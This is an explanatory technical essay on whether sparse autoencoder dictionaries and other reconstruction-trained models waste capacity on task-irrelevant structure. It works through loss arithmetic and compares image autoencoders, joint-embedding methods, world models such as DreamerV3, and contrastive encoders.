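# Do Sparse Dictionary Features Spend Capacity on Task-Irrelevant Structure?

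## What it means for a dictionary to spend capacity on the irrelevant

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use SAEs to break that activity into pieces a person can name, such as one that responds to French text. The full set of learned directions is the SAE's dictionary. It has a limited size, and the SAE learns it without labels, by reproducing the larger network's activity as accurately as it can, regardless of how the dictionary will be used. Someone who later needs the dictionary to spot harmful requests, for example, might find thousands of directions for punctuation and formatting but none that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

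### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Researchers often attach SAEs to it. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

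A feature is a real property of the network or its data. On the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and text surely has more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

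Overlap between features causes few errors when the features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two on/off features share a single number. One adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently with probability p, that happens with probability p². Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because the usual evidence for it, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise when there are dimensions to spare.

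To check whether an activation carries some property, researchers fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to predict the property from the activation. A good score shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also score poorly when the information is present. In the two-feature example, the best linear readout recovers exactly half of each feature's variance no matter how rare the features are, even though the simple nonlinear rule above is almost perfect for rare ones.

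### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take one activation h. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

The vector z has one entry for each learned unit, or latent. Most entries are zero on any given token, so z is a sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each entry by that latent's direction and adds everything up, together with a constant offset:

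$$\hat h = Dz + c$$

The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts U, b, D and c over a large collection of activations to make this loss small:

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. SAE designers usually hold the columns of D at length one. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation.

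An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter code. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use a code longer than its input, because it limits how many entries can be nonzero at once. An SAE therefore has two budgets, the length of the code and the number of nonzero entries, while an ordinary autoencoder has only the first.

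### Width, L0 and what remains

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. The researcher chooses it before training, and it caps how many directions the SAE can use. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues list far larger dictionaries, including one with 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of those latents were live, and the rest were dead, meaning they practically never fire, so the usable width can be much smaller than the nominal width. Width also isn't a count of features, since several latents may cover the same one.

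L0 is the average number of latents active per activation, so the count can vary a good deal from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) limited the total number of active latents across a batch of activations, and found that some inputs used a single latent while others used more than 80.

Irrelevant structure can occupy latents, leaving a relevant feature without one. It can also occupy active slots on a particular token, so that a relevant feature's latent fails to fire when it should.

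Reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the active latents do not reproduce. The standard summary is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. On the scale in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean activation. According to Shi and colleagues, the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance at each of three widths, so up to 35 percent could lie outside the dictionary. A feature without its own latent ends up in that remainder unless other latents happen to reproduce it. Explained variance does not measure whether the missing part matters.

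### Relevant to which task

Structure is task-irrelevant if removing it from the representation would not make a stated task harder. This definition is meaningless until the task is specified. For example, the language of a sentence is irrelevant to counting its words but essential to translating it.

*Position* defends SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and a dictionary for that purpose has to cover structure that any one user doesn't need. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that SAEs suit exploration, while probes and other supervised methods are more direct when the concept is already known. They also warn that different goals, such as a safety audit and a search for where a model stores facts, may call for different properties, and that existing evaluations often fail to separate such goals. Thousands of latents for punctuation are therefore a defect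 only if they leave the dictionary without something that a user needs.

Braun and colleagues use a broader standard, which does not depend on any one user. They call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. By that standard, some structure may vary a great deal but be irrelevant to nearly everything the network does, because later layers make little use of it. They worry that an SAE trained on reconstruction "may waste much of its fixed capacity" on less important features, since reconstruction error does not rank features by importance.

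### What the loss rewards

How the loss does rank them takes only a little algebra. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that each latent serves one feature and that the features lie in perpendicular directions. The total loss then splits into a separate sum for each feature. Consider a feature that is either absent or present with magnitude 1, and that is present on a fraction p of tokens. Without a latent, it costs a squared error of 1 every time it appears. With a latent, the error goes away and only the sparsity penalty λ remains. The latent saves p(1 − λ) on average, so the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most frequent features. (This is the warm-up case of a fuller allocation model, which also handles features that vary continuously.)

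Real features differ in strength as well as frequency. If the magnitude is a instead of 1, the error without a latent is a², the penalty with one is λa, and the saving is p(a² − λa). For a small penalty this is close to

$$\text{saving} \approx p\,a^2$$

Frequency counts once and magnitude counts twice. Usefulness does not enter at all.

Suppose a dictionary has one latent left, which can represent only one of two features. The first is irrelevant to the task, and the second is necessary for it.

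| Feature | Fires on | Magnitude | Saving from a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 1 token in 10 | 3 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Task feature | 1 token in 1,000 | 5 | 0.001 × 25 = 0.025 |

The latent goes to the nuisance by a margin of 36 to 1, even though the task feature is stronger whenever it appears. The task feature would get the latent only if it fired on more than about 1 token in 28 or had a magnitude above 30. A nuisance this common is plausible. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those that fire on more than one token in ten, and the nuisance's latent is right at that threshold.

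If the activations contained only these two features, and the features occurred independently, the one-latent dictionary would look excellent because it would explain about 97 percent of the variance, even though it would represent none of the task feature.

Adding a second latent removes the conflict, because using it still saves 0.025 and no other feature competes for it. Crowding out therefore happens only when the budget is tight, and doesn't depend on the nuisance's frequency alone.

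A nuisance feature can win a latent under limited width by being common, but to win an active slot under limited L0, it has to be strong on the tokens where the task feature appears. Suppose each feature has its own latent, only one latent can be active per token, and both features occur on the same token. Keeping the task latent removes an error of 25 and keeping the nuisance latent removes an error of 9, so the slot goes to the task feature, no matter how often the nuisance feature fires elsewhere.

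This arithmetic relies on idealized assumptions. Features in superposition overlap, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, breaks the rule of one latent per feature. The formula shows which way training pushes a dictionary, but it cannot establish what a particular dictionary contains.

### Three claims

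The complaint that SAEs waste capacity on irrelevant structure bundles together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Capacity goes to task-irrelevant structure.
2. Relevant distinctions go missing from the dictionary, or come out distorted.
3. The first causes the second. This is crowding out.

Counting latents can establish the first claim but gives no evidence about the second, since a wide enough dictionary can hold both the nuisance and the task feature.

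The second claim needs a baseline for what information the activations contain, and a linear probe on the raw activations often provides one. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned chess from move transcripts. They tested how well single latents, cut at a threshold, classified properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.98. The activations therefore encoded these properties, but single latents captured them much less well. Some of that gap may be distortion, where latents respond to the right property but split it, merge it with another or fire at the wrong times.

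The chess result leaves the third claim open, though. The dictionary may lack latents for the missing properties because it used them for something more frequent, or because the sparsity penalty favoured latents for combinations of properties over latents for single ones. In the second case, freeing up width would not help. The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 would look the same in both cases.

### Four ways to test the third claim

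Testing for crowding out means reducing the competition for capacity and checking whether the missing distinction returns. There are four ways to reduce the competition, and each also changes something else.

The most obvious step is to add width. In the worked example, one extra latent is enough. In a real dictionary, the task feature competes for the added latents with every other feature not yet represented, so a modest expansion that fails to recover it is weak evidence against crowding out. Braun and colleagues went from 46,080 latents to 76,800 and saw no noticeable improvement in the trade-off between L0 and how well the network performed on reconstructed activations. That counts against a simple shortage of latents in their setting, but a dictionary of either size could easily fail to learn a feature that appears on one token in a million.

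Narrowing the training data changes p. If the SAE trains only on text where the task feature fires on 1 token in 20, the feature's saving rises to 1.25 and exceeds the nuisance's, provided the nuisance stays as common as before. Shi and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Makelov and colleagues, on a task where GPT-2 small must work out which of two named people receives something. SAEs trained on text from the task performed nearly as well as a dictionary the researchers had built from known labels, and SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The researchers also searched more widely over training settings for the task-specific SAEs, so their better results can't be attributed entirely to the data.

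A researcher can also subtract the dominant nuisance structure from every activation before training. Representing the nuisance then no longer reduces the loss, so the latent it would have used is available for something else. The text, the dictionary width and the form of the loss stay the same. This test matches the causal claim most closely, but superposition can undermine it. If the nuisance direction overlaps with the task feature's direction, the subtraction also removes part of the task feature.

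Finally, one can change the loss. Braun and colleagues replaced reconstruction error with a measure of how much the network's output probabilities change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Under such a loss, a latent for a direction that doesn't affect the output brings no benefit, however large the direction's variance. If the task feature were recovered better under this loss, that would show that reconstruction was the wrong target for the purpose. It would be weaker evidence of crowding out, because a new loss can change every direction in the dictionary at once, and the task feature might return for reasons unrelated to the latents no longer used for the nuisance.

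## Image autoencoders and the pixels that explain most variance

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) raised an earlier version of Braun and colleagues' concern about wasted capacity in SAEs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, they argue that an image autoencoder devotes its capacity to the directions in pixel space that vary most, and that these directions are of little help in recognizing what an image shows. In a photograph of a bird, for instance, the sky may cover most of the pixels, so reproducing its brightness reduces squared error much more than reproducing the beak does.

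### Why a linear autoencoder finds the principal components

In the simplest autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are both plain matrix multiplications. The encoder turns an image of D pixel values into K numbers, with K smaller than D, and the decoder turns them back into D values. Every reconstruction therefore lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, and the best reconstruction of an image is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. By Pythagoras's theorem, the image's squared distance from the mean image is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The outside part is the reconstruction error. Averaged over the dataset, this gives

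$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance inside the subspace} + \text{reconstruction error}$$

The total variance is fixed, so the subspace that captures the most variance gives the lowest error. The first K principal components, found by principal component analysis (PCA), span that subspace. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

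Each extra component reduces the error by exactly its own variance. The SAE example in the previous section followed nearly the same rule, because a rare feature of magnitude a has variance close to p a².

Balestriero and LeCun add labels to this picture. Let X hold one image per column, and let Y hold the matching class labels, with a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The encoder V feeds both a decoder Z and a linear classifier W, and training minimizes

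$$\|W^\top V^\top X - Y\|_F^2 + \beta\,\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\|_F^2$$

They solve this exactly for every weight β. As β goes to zero, the solution becomes the ordinary least-squares classifier, provided K is at least the number of classes. As β grows without limit, it becomes PCA. If the best encoder is the same in both limits, reconstruction and classification are perfectly aligned.

### Measuring the alignment

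To measure partial alignment, let qᵢ be the i-th eigenvector of XᵀX. It has one entry per image, which gives that image's position along the i-th principal component, up to a common scale. The alignment at latent size K is

$$\text{alignment}(K) = \frac{\sum_{i \le K} \|Y^\top Y q_i\|^2}{\sum_{i} \|Y^\top Y q_i\|^2}$$

(The printed formula uses the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, which have the wrong length for this product. The version here follows Balestriero and LeCun's code.)

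The matrix YᵀY has a 1 wherever two images share a class and a 0 elsewhere, so multiplying qᵢ by it replaces each image's entry with the total for its class. A component contributes nothing to the alignment if its positive and negative entries cancel within every class. When all classes are the same size, the alignment measures what share of the best linear fit to the labels from all the pixels remains when the classifier uses only the first K components.

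The measure equals one when the components after K add nothing to the fit, which is trivially true at K = D. For a smaller K, Balestriero and LeCun's condition for perfect alignment is that the top K eigenvectors of XᵀX and those of YᵀY span the same space, but none of their datasets met this condition.

They computed the measure for seven datasets. For images without backgrounds, alignment was already high when K was 20 percent of D, so the complaint hardly applies to them. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes instead of ten, and its alignment was lower, especially at small K. On TinyImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, alignment rose linearly with K and reached one only at K = D.

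That straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. It means every component adds about the same amount to the label fit, whatever its variance, so the top components are neither better nor worse for classification than the others. Randomly assigned labels would produce the same line, because the measure describes the fit to the training images. A linear classifier on raw pixels may also be too weak to reveal much about photographs like these.

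### The projection experiment

Balestriero and LeCun used a stronger classifier, which avoids that problem. They projected TinyImageNet images onto a chosen set of principal components, then trained and tested a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, on the filtered images. The network reached 45 percent accuracy on the top subspace, which held 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent on a bottom subspace that held only 20 percent of the variance. The bottom subspace also gave higher accuracy on their other datasets, except those without backgrounds.

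The two subspaces overlap. Their shares of the variance add up to 110 percent, so both include the components that take the running total from 80 to 90 percent. The 55 percent accuracy therefore does not come only from directions outside the top subspace.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) point out in a direct reply, *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, that the subspaces also differ greatly in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The first five principal components hold 90 percent of the variance, and the other 3,067 share the rest. A bottom subspace therefore needs essentially all the components to hold as much variance as a top one.

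When Ramesh and colleagues instead trained networks on bands with equal numbers of components, the top band predicted CIFAR-10 classes best. The lowest band still gave 20 percent accuracy, twice the chance rate. On ImageNet they split the images by spatial frequency, and every band gave more than 60 percent accuracy, including bands in which a person can't recognize anything. They conclude that images carry class information redundantly, in almost any subspace.

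I think this changes what we can conclude from the 45 and 55 percent figures. An autoencoder has a limited number of dimensions, and dimension for dimension, the high-variance components seem to be a good choice for classification too. The experiment shows that a reconstruction with 90 percent of the variance can lose a lot of useful detail, but not that a different set of K directions would have kept more.

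### Slow learning and equal reconstructions

An autoencoder with enough capacity could in principle reproduce the low-variance detail too. Balestriero and LeCun projected a deep autoencoder's reconstructions onto the principal components at successive stages of training, and found that it learned the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. This held for both convolutional and fully connected autoencoders. An autoencoder can therefore fail to learn a useful distinction because training stopped too soon, in which case extra capacity alone would not help.

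In the same paper's most telling experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they also call ImageNet-10. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct images, while the other also learned to classify them from its latent code, using the labels. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50 to almost 90 percent.

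Reconstruction error is thus a poor guide to whether a code separates the classes. The result also complicates the idea that high-variance structure crowds out class information. Either the code had spare room, or the class information displaced detail that barely affected squared error. Either way, the network could separate the classes without giving up the high-variance structure. The reconstruction-only network was limited more by an objective that didn't reward encoding the classes than by a lack of capacity. Balestriero and LeCun add that the capacity needed to hold both kinds of information grows with image resolution and background complexity.

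### Masking and Gaussian noise

Changing the reconstruction task can provide some of that missing incentive. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct an image with many of its patches hidden. Balestriero and LeCun cite ImageNet accuracies of about 50 percent without masking and 74 percent with it.

In their linear model, masking raised the alignment on CIFAR-100, mostly at small K. The best patch size varied across datasets, and on a dataset of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, every mask larger than a single pixel lowered it. Someone who doesn't know the eventual task has no obvious way to choose the mask. *From Pixels to Components* (2025) also criticizes patch masking because hidden and visible patches often share redundant content such as background, and it proposes masking principal components instead.

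Adding Gaussian noise to the input and training the network to remove it does not help at all in the linear model. Noise of variance s² changes a component's score from v, its variance, to

$$\frac{v^2}{v + s^2}$$

This still increases with v, so the components keep their order and the encoder selects the same K of them.

### When reconstruction beats joint embedding

Joint embedding trains an encoder without reconstructing pixels. The encoder learns either to give similar representations to two altered versions, or views, of the same image, or to predict one view's representation from the other's. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would meet either objective perfectly, so the loss or the architecture has to prevent this, as *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) explains.

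In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) prove when joint embedding or reconstruction is preferable for linear models. Their data have k important components and a set of irrelevant ones that contain only Gaussian noise, with all components in perpendicular directions. They make each view, an altered copy of a sample, by adding ordinary noise plus α times a fresh draw of the irrelevant noise. A larger α makes the alterations target the irrelevant components more strongly.

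With unlimited data, their result comes down to a score for each direction. Write v for the variance of the data along a direction and t for the variance that the alterations add. Each method keeps the k directions with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+t}} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+t}$$

The reconstruction score keeps growing as a direction gets stronger, but the joint-embedding score is a ratio that never exceeds one, so strength alone cannot get a direction selected. With no alterations, t is zero and reconstruction reduces to PCA, while joint embedding scores every direction the same. Joint embedding therefore favors some directions over others only because of the choice of alterations. This fits the criticism, reported in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), that such methods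 do not themselves separate meaningful information from noise.

Let η be the lowest reconstruction score among the important components and δ their lowest joint-embedding score. Van Assel and colleagues prove that reconstruction needs a smaller α than joint embedding if every irrelevant component has variance below η²/δ, and a larger α if every one has variance above it. The theorem doesn't cover cases where some are above and some are below. If the important components all have the same variance and receive the same ordinary noise, η²/δ equals that variance, so the comparison depends on whether the irrelevant components have lower or higher variance than the important ones.

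Suppose an important component has variance 4 and receives ordinary noise of variance 1, while an irrelevant component receives only the targeted noise. Joint embedding gives the important component a score of 0.8 and the irrelevant one 1/(1 + α²), so it discards the irrelevant component only when α is above 0.5, whatever that component's variance. Reconstruction gives the important component a score of about 1.79. An irrelevant component of variance 1 scores at most 1, so reconstruction discards it even at α = 0. If the irrelevant component's variance is 100, reconstruction discards it only when α is above 5.5.

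Supervised learning has no such threshold, because the irrelevant noise averages out with enough labelled examples. When α is too small, both unsupervised methods fail even with more data.

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which they reduced to 50 components before adding 50 components of noise. Reconstruction worked well under almost any alterations when the noise was weak, but poorly when it was strong. Joint embedding needed alterations at least partly targeted at the noise in both cases, and was much less sensitive to the noise's strength. They found the same pattern in two other image datasets and a set of single-cell gene measurements.

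They then trained deep networks on corrupted ImageNet images and fitted linear probes to the results. The table gives percent accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels of each corruption.

| Method | Objective | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstruction | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
| DINO | Joint embedding | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
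| BYOL | Joint embedding | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

The masked autoencoder lost 25.1 percent of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL. DINO is the fairer comparison because it shares an architecture with the masked autoencoder. But each method used its own standard alterations, so the gap can't be attributed to the objective alone.

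Another experiment comes closer to a causal test. Van Assel and colleagues added fog to CIFAR-10 images and then included a little extra fog among the alterations. At the heaviest fog, the accuracy of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, rose from 43.5 to 70.9 percent. Marking a variation as irrelevant can evidently restore a distinction that the variation had obscured. The gains were less consistent for other corruptions and methods, and the theory does not cover corruptions that are entangled with the important features.

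### What carries over to a sparse dictionary

An SAE also minimizes squared error, so the Imagenette result suggests that two dictionaries with the same explained variance could differ widely in the task-relevant information they make available. Van Assel and colleagues' condition suggests that problems are likely when irrelevant features are stronger than relevant ones. Standard SAE training uses no altered views of the input, so nothing in it indicates which variation is irrelevant.

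The PCA theorem itself does not carry over to SAEs. Balestriero and LeCun extend it to powerful nonlinear encoders with a linear decoder, and an SAE's decoder is linear. But the theorem concerns a code shorter than its input, while an SAE's code is usually much longer. Without a sparsity constraint, a code that long could reproduce every activation perfectly, so variance would not determine which structure it kept.

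Sparsity is a different kind of limit, because PCA uses the same K directions for every image, while an SAE can use different latents on every token. Low overall variance therefore raises the risk that a feature is left out of the dictionary much more than the risk that it is left out of the active latents, as in the previous section's nuisance example.

Pixels and activations also differ. Class information is spread so widely across an image that a classifier can still work after most of the variance is removed. A rare concept in a language model may lie along a single direction and be encoded nowhere else, so omitting it would do more harm. But a trained network may already have discarded much of the irrelevant variation in its input before the activations reach an SAE. We can't tell from the image results which effect is larger.

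## Irrelevant backgrounds and random bits in world models and contrastive encoders

The fog and blur in Van Assel and colleagues' experiments damaged the pixels that showed the object. A cleaner test of crowding out leaves the object intact and adds something irrelevant beside it. Researchers have run many such tests on world models, networks that learn to predict what an agent will observe next from what it has seen and done. An agent can practise inside a world model's predictions, which takes far fewer resources than practising in the real environment.

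### Why a background is worth modelling

DreamerV3, a widely used world model, compresses each camera image into a latent state, which combines a memory of earlier steps with a code for the current image. A decoder rebuilds the image from the state, while another component predicts the code from the memory before the image arrives. This lets the model continue without images, feeding each prediction into the next. The agent learns its policy, or rule for choosing actions, during this process, which researchers call imagination.

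In simplified form, the loss is

$$\sum_i (\hat x_i - x_i)^2 + \text{reward error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The sum runs over all pixel values. The distribution q describes the code after the model has processed the image, and p is the model's prediction of the code beforehand. The KL term measures how far q is from p, so it penalizes content the model could not predict.

A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, while the reward is a single number. If the agent's body covers 2 percent of the image, the same improvement per pixel lowers the loss 49 times as much in the background as on the body. Encoding background detail in the state lowers the total loss whenever it reduces the pixel error by more than it adds to the KL term. A background that moves predictably adds little to the KL term, so encoding it is especially likely to lower the total loss, whether or not the agent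 has any use for it.

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, designed an environment to exploit this weakness. They placed 2,500 different grids of randomly coloured squares behind a simulated running cheetah. The elapsed time and the agent's last action together determined which grid appeared, so the background was intricate, fully predictable and useless for planning. DreamerV3 reproduced the grids accurately but blurred the cheetah or drew background over it, especially where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. Backgrounds that the model could not learn to predict did less harm.

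An agent without a world model, whose image encoder trained together with its policy, performed much better. Hutson and colleagues brought some of that advantage to DreamerV3 by weighting each pixel's error according to how strongly the agent's chosen action depends on that pixel, averaged over each object in the image. They also discouraged the encoder from storing the agent's previous action, and the two changes together roughly doubled robustness to the distracting grids. But the reconstructions can't show exactly what information about the cheetah the model had lost, and a blurry reconstruction might still be good enough for some purposes.

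### Losing a shape that needs two bits

In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in an environment with known contents. Each image shows one geometric object. The agent's actions change the object's colour and take it through a cycle of four shapes in three sizes. The object's position is random at every step in most versions, and the background may be a video frame. Rewards are random noise, so they give the model no information about what matters.

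They trained DreamerV3 on each version and fitted small nonlinear networks as probes to its latent state. A low score from these probes is stronger evidence that the state lacks the information than a low score from a linear probe would be. They probed the state just after the model received an image and again after 15 steps of imagination. The scores are percentages.

| What varies besides the object's attributes | Shape, on seeing the image | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, after 15 steps |
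|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position | 99.9 | 67.6 | 92.5 |
| Position and random video frames | 69.4 | 29.0 | 87.5 |
| Position and video played in order | 78.0 | 27.0 | 81.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |

Random position alone doesn't lower shape accuracy when the model first observes the object, but accuracy falls by a third over 15 imagined steps. With a video background, the model often fails to encode the shape even at first, and after 15 steps the probes are little better than chance.

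In a related version with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe on DreamerV3's state identified the correct background 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. So the state holds irrelevant structure and loses a relevant distinction as that structure grows more complex, which means the first two of the three claims about wasted capacity both hold in this model.

The third claim needs more care, because a simple lack of storage can't explain why DreamerV3 lost the object's shape. Its code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, enough for 160 bits per step, while the object's shape, size and colour have only 48 combinations, which fit in six bits. Colour was retained over 15 steps, with 99.7 percent accuracy under random frames and 93.9 percent under ordered video. Changing the object's colour changes all of its pixels, whereas replacing a circle with a pentagon mostly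 changes pixels near the edge. Shape was probably lost because it contributes so little to the pixel error, just as a weak feature contributes little to an SAE's error.

Zhang and colleagues designed StarWM to keep the background out of the state. An attention module selects which parts of the image enter the state. A separate stream reconstructs the rest, and the model discards that stream during imagination. The attention module learns by predicting the agent's action from consecutive frames and by recognizing which frames follow each other, and it gets no training signal from reconstruction error. After 15 imagined steps with random video frames, StarWM's shape accuracy was 99.6 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for DreamerV3.

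One of their partial versions, however, shows that removing irrelevant structure does not by itself bring the relevant structure back. When they added only the separate stream to DreamerV3, the state lost nearly all information about position, as intended. But shape accuracy on seeing the image also fell, from 69 to 40 percent, and size accuracy fell from 99 to 52 percent. The new stream may have encoded the object along with the background, so the state did not need to encode much about either.

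StarWM's filter also depends on assumptions about what is relevant. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, the agent's actions move the ball only indirectly, and StarWM loses track of it. With random backgrounds, StarWM scored 98, against 303 for a version whose attention also learned to predict reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that observations alone cannot determine whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task. Hutson and colleagues' grids change with the agent's actions, so StarWM would presumably make the opposite error and attend to them even though they are irrelevant.

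### Scoring only the agent's pixels

A more direct causal test leaves the background in the input but stops penalizing the model for predicting it wrongly. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with latent action models, which learn from videos that don't record the agent's actions. One network compresses the change between two successive frames into a vector, the latent action. Another network predicts the second frame from the first frame and the latent action. If the agent caused everything that changed, the latent action should describe what the agent did.

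When the background moves, the latent action has to describe that movement too. Fechner and colleagues cite an analysis that found linear models of this kind behave like PCA on differences between frames, so they encode whatever changes most. They also cite experiments in which larger latent actions did not remove the contamination. Like Braun and colleagues' results with wider dictionaries, this is evidence against the idea that the problem is just a shortage of dimensions.

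Their change to the loss is small. Let M be a mask with a 1 on each pixel of the agent and a 0 elsewhere. The new loss is

$$\frac{\|M \odot (\hat x - x)\|_2^2}{\|M\|_1}$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the denominator keeps the scale the same for large and small agents. An error on a background pixel now costs nothing. The table shows how badly a linear probe recovers the true actions from the latent actions, as a fraction of the actions' variance. Lower is better, and the masks come from the simulator.

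| Benchmark | Distractors | Loss on all pixels | Loss on the agent's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | No | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Control Suite | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Meta-World | No | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Meta-World | Yes | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The clearest result comes from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The mask made no useful difference on plain backgrounds but removed nearly all the extra error on moving ones. Crowding out predicts this pattern, since removing competition should help only where it exists. Policies trained on the latent actions also improved, from 64 to 84 percent of an expert's success rate, which is about what the unmasked model achieved without distractors.

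The results on the Control Suite, which has simulated walkers and runners, are less clear. The mask reduced the error there even without distractors, so some of its benefit must come from something other than removing them. The distractors also included camera movement and changes in the agent's colour, which a mask around the agent can't exclude.

Fechner and colleagues also gave both networks the mask as an extra input, so the networks received the agent's location in addition to being scored only there. The comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the background remained in both networks' inputs, and the true actions became much easier to recover once predicting the background no longer lowered the loss.

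### A few random bits

Contrastive encoders, a kind of joint embedding, don't reconstruct anything. They learn to tell examples apart. SimCLR, a standard method, makes two altered views of every image in a batch and trains the encoder to match each view with its partner among all the others. For view i with partner j, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

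where z is the encoder's output for a view, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature that controls how heavily the closest competitors count. Anything that two views share and that differs from image to image will lower this loss. Object class does so, but so does the overall colour of the picture, which is why SimCLR randomly shifts the colours of each view.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) gave each image a random number, written in binary as extra channels beside red, green and blue. The number had nothing to do with the picture, and augmentation left it unchanged, so both views of an image shared it. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 random bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size didn't prevent this, and neither did adding a memory of earlier examples.

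Fifteen bits allow 32,768 different numbers, so in a batch of 128 images, the chance that any of the other 127 shares a given image's number is about 0.4 percent. The number alone therefore almost always identifies the partner. With only five bits, about four other images share each image's number, and the encoder must still use the picture to choose among them. A larger batch makes the matching harder, but each extra bit doubles the batch size required. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

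Once the encoder can solve the matching problem using the bits, learning about the picture hardly lowers the loss any further. Lack of space isn't the cause, since a 64-dimensional output has ample room for 15 bits and a good deal of information about the picture.

Adding the random bits to MNIST digits barely harmed a variational autoencoder of the same size. It had to reconstruct the digits as well as the bits, so representing the bits perfectly left most of its loss unchanged. Similarly, however well an SAE reproduces a nuisance, its loss still includes the error on the rest of the activation. The SAE therefore still has a reason to represent a relevant feature, and a nuisance can only interfere by taking a latent or an active slot that the feature would have used.

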